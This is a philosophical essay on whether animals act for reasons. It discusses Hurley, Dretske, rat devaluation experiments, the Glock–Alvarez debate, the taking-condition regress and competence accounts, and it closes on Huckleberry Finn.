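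She thinks philosophers miss this possibility because they start with belief. A reason for a belief looks like a premise, and premises seem to require concepts. But a reason to act isn't a reason to believe that one should act. Suppose a nurse has promised to be in two places at noon. She has a real reason to go to each, although she can act on only one of them. If these were just reasons for two conflicting beliefs about where she should go, it would be hard to see how she could have both. So even if reasons for belief must be conceptual, reasons for action might not be. This removes one obstacle but does little to show that animals have reasons, because McDowell's hiker was also deciding what to do, and he still required her to be able to step back.

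### Two conditions for a reason to be the animal's own

One of Hurley's conditions is holism, which means that what the animal perceives does not by itself determine what it does. Its action also depends on its goal, so it can try different means to the same end and use the same means for different ends. A chimpanzee that wants a banana might climb for it, rake it in with a stick or beg for it, and it might use the same stick to threaten a rival. The sprinkler fails this condition because heat always sets it off.

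Some animal behaviour also fails this test. Rats learn to approach the place where food usually arrives, and they keep approaching even on an omission schedule, where the experimenter arranges things so that approaching stops the food from coming. So they aren't approaching as a means to getting food. Their behaviour is still partly flexible, since they approach less once the food has made them ill.

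The other condition is normativity, or room for mistakes. There has to be a difference between pursuing one goal badly and pursuing another goal well. A thermostat has a simple kind of holism, because it does different things in different conditions to reach the same temperature. But if it stops heating the room at 17 degrees, its dispositions alone don't determine whether it has failed to reach 20 or succeeded in reaching 17.

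Hurley thinks two differences between an animal and a thermostat together make it possible for the animal to make mistakes. First, the animal's control of its behaviour is much more complex, and may include predicting the results of its movements, trying out alternatives in advance and trading one goal off against another. Second, its evolutionary history gives its capacities functions, so what it does can differ from what it is supposed to do. She admits she has no conclusive argument that this is enough.

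Hurley has a reply to anyone who thinks that having concepts would settle which rule a creature is following. A man might reason that if Ann outranks Bob and Bob outranks Carl, then Ann outranks Carl, but fail to draw the same kind of conclusion about the heights of three trees. He may have made a mistake in following a general rule, or he may have correctly followed a different rule that covers only social relations. Saul Kripke made this sort of problem famous in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Because it arises even for people who have concepts and language, Hurley thinks that simply having concepts can't solve it.

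This seems right, but the man, like McDowell's hiker and unlike a rat, can admit his mistake. Kripke's problem would arise again about what he is admitting. Even so, a creature that can accept correction seems to make mistakes in a richer sense than one that only fails to do what its ancestors did.

Neither condition requires concepts that meet the generality constraint. An animal can combine its goals with various means even if it cannot freely recombine the parts of its thoughts. Hurley concludes that animals may live on "islands of practical rationality", acting for reasons in one kind of situation but not in another with the same logical structure. She also allows that an agent's own reasons can be unconscious, as some human reasons may be.

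One could object that an animal that can recombine means and ends already has rudimentary concepts. Hurley regards this as a choice of terminology.

### Sheba and the candies

Hurley's best-known example is Sheba, a chimpanzee who worked with the psychologist Sarah Boysen. Boysen offered Sheba two dishes of candies, one with more than the other. Whichever dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the remaining dish. She would have gotten more candies by pointing to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger one, well above chance.

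Boysen had already taught Sheba the numerals 1 to 4. When Boysen put numerals in the dishes instead of candies, Sheba began choosing the smaller numeral, again well above chance and without further training. When the candies came back, Sheba went back to pointing at the larger amount. The pattern was similar in a version without a partner chimpanzee.

On Hurley's interpretation, the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that she didn't have when she was looking at candies. She pointed at the smaller numeral as a means to getting more candies. When she pointed at the candies themselves, she may have been acting like the rats, which keep approaching food even when doing so is self-defeating.

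A rival interpretation is that Sheba understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. Psychologists call this a failure of inhibition, and young children seem to have a similar problem. James Russell and colleagues (1991) gave each child two boxes with windows that only the child could see through. If the child pointed to the box with the chocolate, the experimenter got the chocolate, and if the child pointed to the empty box, the child got it. Children under three kept pointing to the chocolate. In a later study, three-year-olds did better when they pointed with an arrow on a dial instead of a finger, though not from the first trial. But other researchers found that three-year-olds could do the original task, so it is unclear how much the comparison tells us about Sheba.

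Boysen and colleagues (1999) tested five chimpanzees with candies in one dish and a numeral in the other. If the problem was the chimpanzees' attraction to the candies, this task should have been especially hard, because the numeral had no such attraction. Three of the five did as well as they had with two numerals. The other two performed at chance, one because it always chose the candies and the other because it always chose the numeral. Boysen's group had also tried replacing the candies with rocks, which didn't help significantly, even though rocks aren't food. Hurley thinks both results favour her interpretation. She also notes that later work with mixed dishes produced different results, and says that her argument doesn't depend on the experimental results.

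I think she can safely say this, because the rival interpretation only partly weakens her case. If Sheba couldn't resist the candies, her reason wasn't tied to numerals, and the case is a poor example of an island. But Sheba still seems to have acted for a reason whenever she pointed at the smaller numeral.

### Monkeys and dominance

Hurley's other main example is a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, and works out that A dominates C without ever seeing those two together. It can use this information for various purposes, such as choosing an ally or keeping out of the way. But if it sees that tree A has more fruit than tree B, and B has more than tree C, it might be unable to work out that A has more than C. Evolution could have produced the ability for social life, where it was most useful, without making it available for foraging.

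Hurley presents this only as a possibility. Some evidence supports it, since primates in the wild make such inferences about their companions from a young age but need intensive training to make them about objects in a laboratory. The difference might also be due to practice or interest. A monkey that cares about rank but not about coloured boxes could do badly with the boxes for that reason alone.

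Her third example comes from chimpanzees competing for food. A low-ranking chimpanzee watched someone hide food, and was more likely to go for it if a dominant rival hadn't seen where it went. The chimpanzee seemed to be acting in light of what the rival had seen. Yet in a cooperative game, chimpanzees trusted a helper who pointed to the wrong box, even though they had watched an experimenter switch the boxes while the helper was away. Perhaps chimpanzees can take account of what others have seen when they compete for food but not when they cooperate. Or the low-ranking chimpanzee may just have learned that trying is pointless when the animal that was there when the food was hidden is still around.

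People's reasoning depends on context too. In Peter Wason's card task, people see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and must test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They need to turn over the D and the 7, but between 90 and 95 percent of people get this wrong, including people with training in logic. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do much better if the rule says that someone must meet a requirement to take a benefit, such as being an adult to drink beer. We would still say that a barman who checks the right customers is acting for a reason, even if he would fail the version with letters and numbers. But the barman can learn to see that the two problems are alike, and the monkey may never do so.

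### Dretske on how a representation can explain an action

An animal can represent something without the representation's content affecting what the animal does. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, illustrated this with a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a word at a certain pitch. The glass would have broken whatever the word meant. In *Minimal rationality* (2006), Dretske distinguishes doing something for a reason, which he calls minimal rationality, from doing it for a good reason. Minimal rationality requires the content of the animal's thought to explain what it does, whereas the meaning of the soprano's word doesn't explain why the glass broke.

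His account of how this could happen relies on learning. Consider a young bird that has never seen a monarch butterfly:

1. Something in the bird's brain becomes active whenever an orange and black butterfly is in view. This state carries information about butterflies, but it doesn't yet make the bird avoid them.
2. The bird eats a monarch, which is poisonous, and vomits.
3. Because that state occurred along with a nasty meal, learning connects it to turning away.
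4. The bird later sees a harmless butterfly with similar markings, and turns away from it.

The bird makes a mistake at the last step. The state now has the function of signalling a nasty butterfly, and it can signal one incorrectly. Its content also helps explain the bird's behaviour, since the state came to control the bird's movements through learning because of what it had signalled.

Dretske distinguishes the cause that triggers an event from the cause that set things up so the trigger would have that effect. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, but an electrician's work explains why pressing the button rings a bell. On Dretske's view, reasons explain behaviour in the second way. When a bird sees a butterfly and turns away, the sight triggers the turn, and what the bird learned about such butterflies explains why the sight has that effect.

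This is how he excludes reflexes and devices. A person blinks when something flies at her eye, and the nerve signal that makes her blink carries information about the approaching object. But the signal makes her blink because of natural selection, not because of anything she has learned. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches on the heating. An engineer connected the strip to the heating because its bending indicates the temperature. That information therefore explains what the engineer did, and the reasons belong to the engineer rather than the thermostat.

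Dretske also distinguishes minimal rationality from behaviour that helps an animal survive. Blinking helps an animal survive but isn't minimally rational, because thought doesn't control it. The bird that refuses the harmless butterfly acts for a reason, even though it misses a good meal.

It is less clear that learning is necessary. An exact copy of the experienced bird that came into existence by accident would turn away from the same butterflies, but on Dretske's view it would have no reason for doing so because it had never learned anything. People also act sensibly on thoughts they have never acted on before. A tenant who leaves her first burning building has no good or bad experience of leaving one. Dretske would have to explain her action as a new combination of things she has learned, which makes his account more complicated than it looks with the bird. Some critics think the account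 works better for animals than for people.

The account may also count too much behavior as acting for reasons. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever because pressing brings food, and then presses so often that it would keep pressing even if it no longer wanted the food. Learning still explains the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, so Dretske's condition seems to be met, yet the rat isn't pressing in order to get anything. It would help to have a test for whether a rat's goal still affects what it does.

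### The devaluation experiment

There are two simple explanations of why a trained rat presses a lever. One is that past rewards have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing. If so, the food helped form the habit, but the rat needn't represent the food when it presses. The other is that the rat wants the food and represents pressing as leading to it. Both explanations predict that the rat will press, so watching it press doesn't show which is correct.

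Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate them. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. Then they gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and the other half an aversion to the free food. When they put the rats back with the lever, which no longer produced any food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Adams and Dickinson got this result in two experiments, one that provided the two foods on separate days and one that alternated them within each session.

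The design deals with several other explanations. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference between the groups. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The final test also needed to leave out the food, because getting food that now disgusted the rats might have weakened a mere habit of pressing. Since pressing produced nothing, the rats had to combine what they had learned at the lever with what they had learned elsewhere about the food.

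Later experimenters have used much the same procedure. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, a study of brain inflammation, rats first learned to press a lever for a sugar solution. Then, on each of three days, the experimenters let them drink it freely for 30 minutes and injected half with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and the other half with harmless saline. Over the next two days, each rat had two ten-minute tests with the lever and no sugar.

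In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to their reward pressed the lever much less than rats without one (*F*(1, 56) = 24.3, *p* < 0.001). But rats in these experiments often don't stop pressing altogether. Dickinson later speculated that the remaining pressing in his own rats was habit, so a single rat may press partly to get the food and partly out of habit.

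### When pressing becomes a habit

The amount of training often affects whether an animal acts for a reward or out of habit. According to *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), rats press a lever for the sake of the food early on, but with overtraining the pressing becomes a habit. In a 1982 experiment, Adams found that devaluing the food made rats press less if they had earned about 100 rewards beforehand, but not if they had earned about 500.

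A rat with such a habit still finds the food disgusting. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed about as much as other rats while pressing produced no pellets. Once pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less (*F*(1, 18) = 19.3, *p* < 0.001). So their dislike of the pellets affected their pressing only when the pellets were in front of them.

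Overtraining doesn't always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported the opposite. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that control by the goal even seemed to grow with training when the reward depended on how many times the rats pressed. In another experiment, overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, but the same rats pulled a chain less.

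Dickinson's suggested explanation is that an animal that performs an action constantly no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't, so it loses track of the connection between the action and the result. An experiment with preschool children fits this idea. The children performed actions to watch short video clips, and then watched one clip until they were tired of it. Children who had chosen between two actions during training now preferred the action that led to the other clip, while those who had practised the actions one at a time chose both equally.

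These results make it hard to say that rats in general do or don't act for reasons. The same rat can press a lever to get food in its first week and out of habit in its fifth, and the movement may look identical. People also act out of habit, as when someone who has moved house drives to her old address after work.

### Belief and desire in a rat

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Heyes and Dickinson drew on this work to propose two criteria for explaining an action by a belief and a desire. The belief criterion requires the action to depend on what the animal has learned about its results, so that the animal does it less when the action stops producing the result. The desire criterion requires the action to depend on how much the animal wants that result. Walking to the food tray meets the desire criterion but fails the belief criterion, because rats keep doing it on an omission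 schedule, where approaching the tray cancels the food. Pressing a lever can meet both, because rats press less when pressing no longer brings food and when they no longer want the food.

Hurley explains that rats that have become ill after eating sugar immediately avoid the place where it arrives, but keep pressing the lever for it until they have tasted it again. When experimenters pair the food with illness on several days, the rats get this second taste as part of the procedure. Hunger works in a similar way. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that rats trained while hungry don't press any less when they are less hungry, unless they have already eaten the pellets in that state. Apparently a rat has to learn from experience that pellets aren't as good when it is less hungry.

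Desire works somewhat differently in people. Someone who gets food poisoning from a restaurant doesn't need to eat there again before she stops booking tables. Still, the rats' wants end up affecting what they do for the food, as the criterion requires.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to the use of omission schedules and favoured an evolutionary approach to animal beliefs. Failing such a test might not show that an animal has no beliefs about its actions. Outside a laboratory, walking towards food almost never makes it vanish, so an animal might reasonably be slow to believe that it does. A rat that has earned hundreds of pellets by pressing could also take a while to accept that pressing now prevents them.

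Heyes and Dickinson (1995) reply in *Folk psychology won't go away* that this makes it too easy to protect a belief–desire explanation from contrary evidence. They also present data on why animals on these schedules keep returning to the food. The animal gets food when it withdraws, and getting the food makes it approach again. If it were acting on a belief about what brings food, it should learn from this to stay back. They admit that no single experiment can refute a belief-based explanation, because one can always adjust some other assumption. They defend their criteria as useful in practice, though not logically decisive.

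There may be a simpler explanation of how a rat passes both tests. Perhaps pressing calls up the idea of the food, that idea calls up nausea, and nausea makes the rat stop. The rat would then be following a chain of associations without ever combining a belief with a desire. The simplest version of this account has trouble explaining why the rat keeps pressing until it tastes the sugar a second time. Before that taste, the rat already avoids the place where sugar arrives, so it seems to connect sugar with being ill. A defender of the account can answer that approaching and pressing depend on different associations, but this makes the account less simple.

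Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object to a different assumption, that pressing a lever is enough to show that a rat understands it is causing something. The devaluation experiment shows at most that the rat connects pressing with a particular food, and that this connection and the food's value jointly affect what it does. That is very close to strength two but far from strength four, because a rat could behave this way without ever taking the food to be a reason for pressing.

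### How small can an island of reason be?

A sceptic may accept that Sheba and the monkey are skilled but deny that a skill tied to one situation has anything to do with reason. If the facts that A outranks B and B outranks C are good grounds for thinking that A outranks C, the same pattern of inference should work when comparing fruit trees. A monkey that can't see this arguably doesn't see why its grounds are good, even when they are about rank.

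Hurley partly agrees. She finds it implausible that an animal could act for a reason it can't generalise at all, but she requires only some generalising within a context. Sheba, for instance, could use her rule with different pairs of numerals. This seems a sensible compromise, because people don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs either, and we still think they have reasons.

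The philosopher Caroline Arruda and the psychologist Daniel Povinelli raise a problem for this compromise with experiments on a chimpanzee named Megan and her companions. Megan learned to use a hooked stick to pull in a platform with a banana on it, but she didn't apply this to a similar task in which the hook had to go round a simple post. In another experiment, the chimpanzees had one stick with a rigid hook and another with a springy hook that bent uselessly. When both sticks were already in position next to bananas, the chimpanzees learned to abandon the springy one. But when they had to pick up a stick and carry it to the banana, they were willing to take the springy one, even if it bent in their hands.

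Arruda and Povinelli argue that Hurley would have to say these chimpanzees often aren't acting as agents, because they can't transfer a reason from one stick problem to the next. I think this misreads her. She says that creatures with full concepts can take information apart and transfer it to new contexts, but that animals can act for reasons without this ability. Still, the experiments raise the question of how small an island can be. If a chimpanzee's reason for choosing the rigid hook disappears when someone moves the sticks a few feet away, it is hard to distinguish that reason from a trained response to one arrangement of objects. Hurley gives no minimum size, and I doubt there is a precise one.

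### Simpler causes and chimpanzee agency

Many animals reach the same goal by different means, and comparative psychologists often take this to show that the animals are pursuing the goal. Arruda and Povinelli think the word "goal" is ambiguous. Eating serves the goal of no longer being hungry, but an animal can eat without representing that goal. Behavior that looks like the flexible pursuit of a goal might therefore be a collection of separate responses that evolution or training has made useful. Arruda and Povinelli also argue that an explanation that appeals to beliefs and desires can be the best one available to us even if the animal doesn't have those beliefs and desires.

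Aguilera (2013), in *Mindedness*, thinks that some insect behaviour can't be explained by reflexes alone and needs a computational explanation, but that this doesn't justify saying insects have minds. If he is right, showing that an animal's behaviour is too complicated to be a reflex isn't enough to show that the animal has reasons.

To tell whether an animal acts for a reason or from a simpler cause, we need cases in which the two would lead to different behaviour. The devaluation experiment is persuasive because habit and desire would lead a rat to behave differently once it no longer likes its food. We have no equally neat test for most of what chimpanzees do in the wild, but that is no reason to assume the simpler explanation is right. Habits, associations and beliefs are also simple in different ways, and explaining a varied life by hundreds of separate habits isn't obviously simpler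 than explaining it by a few wants and some knowledge of the surroundings.

Arruda and Povinelli allow that chimpanzees may have reasons. They distinguish reason-considered action, in which an agent thinks about her reasons as her own, from reason-directed action, in which reasons guide what she does without her thinking about them. Stirring soup is reason-directed, and so is driving home safely without being able to remember deciding to make any of the turns. They think most human action is like this, and that a chimpanzee can act this way too if it can prefer some things to others, keep track of the facts that bear on getting what it prefers, and direct its body accordingly.

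Arruda and Povinelli's main example is Megan, a chimpanzee who had learned to put a 7-kilogram box on a platform in return for a slice of banana. After four trials, the experimenters replaced the box with one that looked the same but weighed 1.5 kilograms. Megan swung it much too high, but recovered and put it in the right place. Over the next few trials, she lifted it less high. The other six chimpanzees in the group made the same kind of error, as people do. Arruda and Povinelli take Megan's behavior to show that she had an aim and that things hadn't gone as she intended.

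I find this less convincing than the evidence from rats. Hurley points out that a system for controlling movement may predict the effects of its own commands, and that an error in such a prediction is a local glitch, not a mistake by the whole animal. Megan's arm used the force that the last box had needed, which is the sort of error such a system would make. It would happen whether she was lifting the box to get a banana or out of habit. To find out which, one could let her eat bananas until she no longer wanted them, then see whether she still lifted the box.

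## Whether an agent must take a fact to favour its action

If Megan really was lifting the box to get a banana, then the fact that moving the box earns her food guided what she did. Hans-Johann Glock, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, thinks that an animal like this acts for a reason. Maria Alvarez, a philosopher at King's College London, thinks that the animal must also take the fact to count in favour of what it does. They disagree about whether acting for a reason requires strength four or only strength two.

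### Glock's argument from facts

Glock has made his case in several papers, most fully in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals*. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A reason for acting is a fact, such as the fact that it is raining, and not a state of the agent's mind.
2. Some animals perceive facts about their surroundings and adjust what they do to those facts in pursuit of their own goals.
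3. An animal that does this acts in the light of facts that are reasons for it.
4. So some animals act for reasons.

Niederl (2021) explains in *Practical Animal Reasoning* that, for Glock, the second premise requires an animal to be able to respond to the same stimulus in different ways, as when a dog learns not to attack strangers. The animal also needs separate representations of how things are and of what it wants. Leopard frogs supposedly lack these, because they snap at any black spot in view, whether or not it is a fly and whether or not they are hungry. A pig that looks for mud only when it wants to wallow is a better candidate for having them.

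The first premise removes an apparent obstacle to animals acting in the light of their reasons. On Glock's view, a woman's reason for taking an umbrella is that it is raining. She only has to notice the weather to be aware of that reason, and a dog can notice the weather too. If a reason were a mental state, acting in the light of it might seem to require awareness of one's own mind.

The first premise also has support that doesn't depend on animals. Starzak and Schlicht (2023), in *Can affordances be reasons?*, describe Mathilde, whose doctor tells her to fast because she is having an operation the next day. The operation is both a reason for her to fast and her reason for fasting. If normative reasons were facts and motivating reasons were mental states, nobody could act for the same reason there was to act, which Glock thinks is absurd.

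The controversial step is the one from the third premise to the conclusion. If the man at the end of the bar is a spy, someone who waves to him is waving to a spy, even if she doesn't know that he is one. Similarly, if the coolness of the mud is a reason for the pig to lie in it, a pig that responds to the coolness is responding to a reason, even if it doesn't know that the coolness is a reason. Glock thinks this is enough for the pig to act *for* a reason. His critics think the pig must also take the coolness to favour lying in the mud.

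Glock concedes that animals don't think of reasons as reasons, because he believes that doing so takes some language. But he denies that an agent must think of reasons this way to act for them. He argues that nobody could develop an ability to reflect on her own reasons unless she already had some. However, she could have had reasons without acting for them. A baby, for example, has normative reasons before she can reflect on anything, since some facts already count in favour of her drinking milk. A sceptic could say that children begin to act for reasons and to reflect on them at the same time, as they learn to talk.

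### Two replies to Glock

In *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism* (2012), Keil replies to an earlier version of the argument and doubts that the first premise helps. Glock points out that people explain themselves by saying "because it's raining", not "because I believe it's raining". Keil answers that nobody would say "because it's raining" unless she believed it, so mentioning the belief would be redundant. He also thinks that Glock misreads Davidson, Glock's main opponent about what reasons are. For Davidson, the event of coming to believe something causes the action, while what the person believes makes the action reasonable. If Glock means, as he says, that people act in the light of facts *as they see them*, the two theories are very similar.

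Keil himself thinks that facts become reasons only when someone adopts them as reasons, and he ties this to the practice of asking for and giving reasons. Animals don't take part in this practice. They may do things that an observer can evaluate in the light of the facts, but Keil thinks this light "is in the eye of the beholder".

This can't be right as a claim about normative reasons if a fire counts in favour of a sleeping tenant's leaving. It is more plausible as a claim about motivating reasons. Even then, Keil moves from adopting a fact as a reason (strength four) to being able to justify oneself with it (strength five). He can quote Glock in support, since Glock once wrote that what counts is the agent's ability to justify her beliefs and actions. By 2019, however, Glock had set this idea of rationality aside because it excludes animals from the start.

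Alvarez's objection doesn't depend on a public practice. She agrees with Glock that reasons are facts, a view she defended at length in *Kinds of Reasons* (2010). Her reply to him, "Intelligence and reasons in animals", is a chapter of *Wittgenstein and Beyond*, edited in his honour by Pfisterer, Rathgeb and Schmidt. As Niederl and Virányi quote her, she requires "some sort of normative or axiological thinking", which means thinking about what one ought to do or what is good or bad. A pig that responds to the coolness of the mud may never think about either.

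Alvarez has a further reason for doubt, which Niederl explains in *Why did the chicken really cross the road?* Alvarez thinks facts are structured like statements, so a creature that can't grasp such structures can't appreciate what a fact favours. Niederl replies that we can think of reasons as states of affairs, which are less finely divided than statements. The mud's being cool could then be a reason for a pig that doesn't separate the mud from its coolness in thought. This answers the point about structure, but the pig would still have to take the mud's being cool to favour something.

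In his 2021 paper, Niederl goes further than Glock and argues that some animals can think of reasons as reasons without language. Part of his evidence is research suggesting that animals attribute intentions to one another. This research helps answer the objection that a creature can't understand reasons without understanding intentions, but it doesn't show that these animals understand reasons. A chimpanzee might see that another is trying to reach a banana without considering whether anything counts in favour of reaching for it.

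### What is the reason of someone who is mistaken?

If reasons are facts, it is hard to say what someone's reason is when she acts on a falsehood. The tenant who mistakes steam for smoke leaves the building, but her reason cannot be the fact that there is a fire, because there is no fire. The same difficulty arises when Malcolm's dog barks up the wrong tree.

It would be odd to go back to saying that the tenant's reason is her belief, as an example in Jonathan Dancy's *Practical Reality* (2000) shows. If someone believes that pink rats are living in his shoes, the fact that he believes it may be a good reason for him to see a doctor. But when he shakes out his shoes, his reason is that rats are living in them, not that he believes they are. Dancy prefers to say that a falsehood can be someone's reason. On his view, the tenant's reason for leaving was that the building was on fire, although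 it wasn't.

Alvarez keeps the idea that reasons are facts and says that the tenant acted for an apparent reason. Saying that the tenant believed there was a fire explains why she left, but doesn't give a genuine reason for which she left. Glock suggests that people can act on "potential facts", which is harder to understand, since a fact that doesn't obtain doesn't seem to be a fact.

A true belief isn't always enough either. Jennifer Hornsby imagines a skater who keeps to the edge of a pond because a friend told him that the ice in the middle was thin. The friend had no idea whether it was and just wanted him to stay near the edge, but the ice does happen to be thin. It still seems wrong to say that he keeps to the edge because the ice is thin, since he would have done the same if it had been thick. Some philosophers conclude that a fact can be someone's reason only if they know it.

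None of these views makes mistakes a special problem for animals, because each applies to the dog as well as to the tenant. Mistakes do reduce what Glock gains from his first premise, though. He wanted to explain an animal's action by the facts around it, but when the animal is mistaken, he has to explain the action by how things seem to the animal. That brings back Davidson's doubts about whether a creature without language can represent that something is so. Glock still doesn't require the animal to think about its own mind, but if Keil is right, neither does Davidson's account of action.

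### The taking condition and the tortoise

Alvarez's requirement needs an explanation of what it is to take a fact to favour something. The most developed discussion of this is about inference. In "What is inference?" (2014), Paul Boghossian defends the taking condition, according to which a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

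He motivates it with the example of a habitually depressed man. Whenever this man thinks "I am having so much fun", this causes him to think that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The man hasn't inferred the second thought from the first, and a natural explanation is that he doesn't take his having fun to support any conclusion about suffering. So a thought can cause another thought without being the thinker's reason for it.

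The condition becomes a problem if taking is a further belief. Suppose a woman believes that it rained last night, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. She infers that the streets are wet.

1. By the taking condition, she takes her two premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of this.
2. Suppose that taking them to support it means believing that they do.
3. This belief has to contribute to her drawing the conclusion. If it merely caused the conclusion, she would be like the depressed man.
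4. The obvious way for a belief to contribute is as a premise, so she is now inferring the conclusion from three premises.
5. By the taking condition, she must take these three premises to support the conclusion, which requires another belief, and so on without end.

The regress is closely related to one in Lewis Carroll's 1895 story "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets it to accept that if the first two claims are true, the third must be. He writes this down as another premise, but the tortoise points out that it hasn't yet accepted that the three premises together lead to the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding premises forever, because the tortoise never infers anything from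 them.

The same regress arises with actions. If the tenant has to believe that the fire favours leaving, and this belief is one more consideration in light of which she leaves, she will need another belief about what the two considerations favour, and so on without end. Then no one, including adults, could act for reasons.

Boghossian knows about the regress, and suggests that the thinker follows a rule of inference. He doesn't think that taking is a belief that serves as a further premise. But if following a rule means accepting it and then working out what it requires in a particular case, the working out is itself an inference. He admits that we may have to treat following a rule as something we can't analyse further. This stops the regress, but makes it very hard to say whether a pig ever follows a rule.

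The regress refutes only one account of what strength four involves. In a handout for a talk on their joint work, Melis says that looking at a reason as a reason takes an ability to pick out the reason and assess how it bears on the response. It doesn't take a conscious thought that the reason supports the response, or a command of the concept of a reason, which few people fully have. But if assessing how the reason bears on the response means making a further judgement that serves as a premise, the regress could start again.

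Perhaps an animal can perceive directly that something calls for a response. Starzak and Schlicht consider affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities for action that surroundings offer a creature, given its abilities. A cup is graspable for a creature with suitable hands. A fox might see a gap in a hedge as something to go through without having any beliefs about reasons. Starzak and Schlicht recognise that this can't be the whole explanation, because a creature faces many affordances at once and must be related in some special way to the one it acts on. A fox on a clifftop has an opportunity to jump off, but it would be in danger if it took that opportunity to favour jumping.

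### Competence instead of belief

Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan explain the connection between a reason and a response by appeal to a competence rather than a belief about reasons.

In "What Apparent Reasons Appear to Be" (2015), Sylvan argues that it isn't enough to be aware of a fact that happens to be a reason. Suppose a visitor sees that the flame in a gas boiler is yellow. That can be a sign of carbon monoxide, so it is a reason to leave. But if she has no idea of this, it isn't irrational for her to stay. Like the pig, she is aware of a fact that is a reason, but it has no significance for her. Sylvan wants to explain what she lacks without requiring her to form a belief about reasons. On his account, a gas engineer is competently attracted to treating the yellow flame as a reason to leave, and the visitor isn't. In *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), Lord describes what the engineer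 has as a kind of know-how, knowing how to use a fact as a reason for a particular response.

Appealing to competence avoids the regress because a competence isn't another premise. A cyclist's sense of balance helps determine what she does when the road slopes, without giving her a fact about the road. In the same way, the engineer's competence leads her to leave when she sees the flame. This account also fits skilled action better than a requirement that agents explicitly endorse their reasons. Starzak and Schlicht borrow an example from Arruda and Povinelli of a footballer who dribbles to the left of a defender. She has no time to endorse a reason for going left, but her training has made her sensitive to how the defender is standing.

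On this account, an agent can also act competently and still be mistaken. A good archer can shoot competently but miss because of a gust of wind. A tenant who leaves because of steam that looks just like smoke may be equally competent, since the situation seemed to call for leaving.

Bad reasoning is a harder case for Lord and Sylvan. A gambler who has seen black come up five times bets on red because she thinks that red is due. She bets for a reason, but it is a terrible one, and she isn't exercising any competence when she moves from the run of blacks to the bet. The taking condition can easily explain why she still counts as betting for a reason, because she takes the run to support betting on red. Lord and Sylvan mainly explain how people respond to *good* reasons, so they need to add something to cover her case. They could say that she is disposed to treat the run of blacks the way a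 competent person treats a good reason. For example, she would be less keen to bet after a run of two. That seems plausible, and it still doesn't require her to have a belief about reasons.

### Could an animal have the competence?

A dog goes to the front door when its owner puts on her walking boots, which are evidence that there is going to be a walk. If the dog merely has a habit, it will go to the door whenever it sees the boots. A dog with a competence should instead stay in its basket if it has a sore paw and doesn't want a walk. It should also stay there if the owner has the boots on but is carrying a suitcase, provided the dog knows she never takes it along when she travels.

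The devaluation experiments show that rats can do something like the first of these, since they press a lever less when they no longer want the food. The suitcase is a better test of whether the dog is sensitive to what the boots favour, because the boots are still there and the dog still wants a walk. If the dog has seen boots and suitcases together many times, it may just have learned another habit. The evidence would be stronger if the dog had only seen them separately and stayed in its basket the first time they appeared together, although a sceptic could still say one association had cancelled the other.

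This competence can be narrow. Someone can know how to drive on dry roads but not on ice, and a dog could be good at responding to signs of a walk and to little else. Lord and Sylvan's account therefore fits well with Hurley's islands of practical rationality. It leaves open how narrow a competence can be, though an ability that works only for one pair of boots in one hallway would hardly count as one.

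Animals can also resemble the gambler. A dog barks at the postman every morning, and he always leaves. If the dog barks to make him leave, it seems to be acting for a reason, though not a good one, because he was leaving anyway. If it would bark just as much at a postman it wanted to stay, it isn't barking for that reason.

Niederl and Virányi use Sylvan's idea to explain what it is to cognise a fact as favouring a response, so for them a dog with the right competence would reach strength four, which seems a little generous. Such a dog is sensitive to what a fact favours as well as to the fact itself, and this is more than Glock requires. But it could have the competence without being able to pick out the boots as its reason and ask whether they are a good one. Someone who thinks acting for a reason requires the ability to step back from it won't accept competence as a substitute. Alvarez's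 demand for normative thinking is less specific, and it is unclear whether a competence would satisfy her.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes it is wrong to help Jim, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men looking for runaways ask who is on the raft, Huck finds he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he feels bad because he thinks he was too weak to do the right thing.

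In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck deserves moral praise because he responds to Jim's humanity and to their friendship, which are what make it right to protect Jim. On a Kantian view, by contrast, an action has moral worth only if the agent represents it as right. Huck fails this test because he believes that protecting Jim is wrong.

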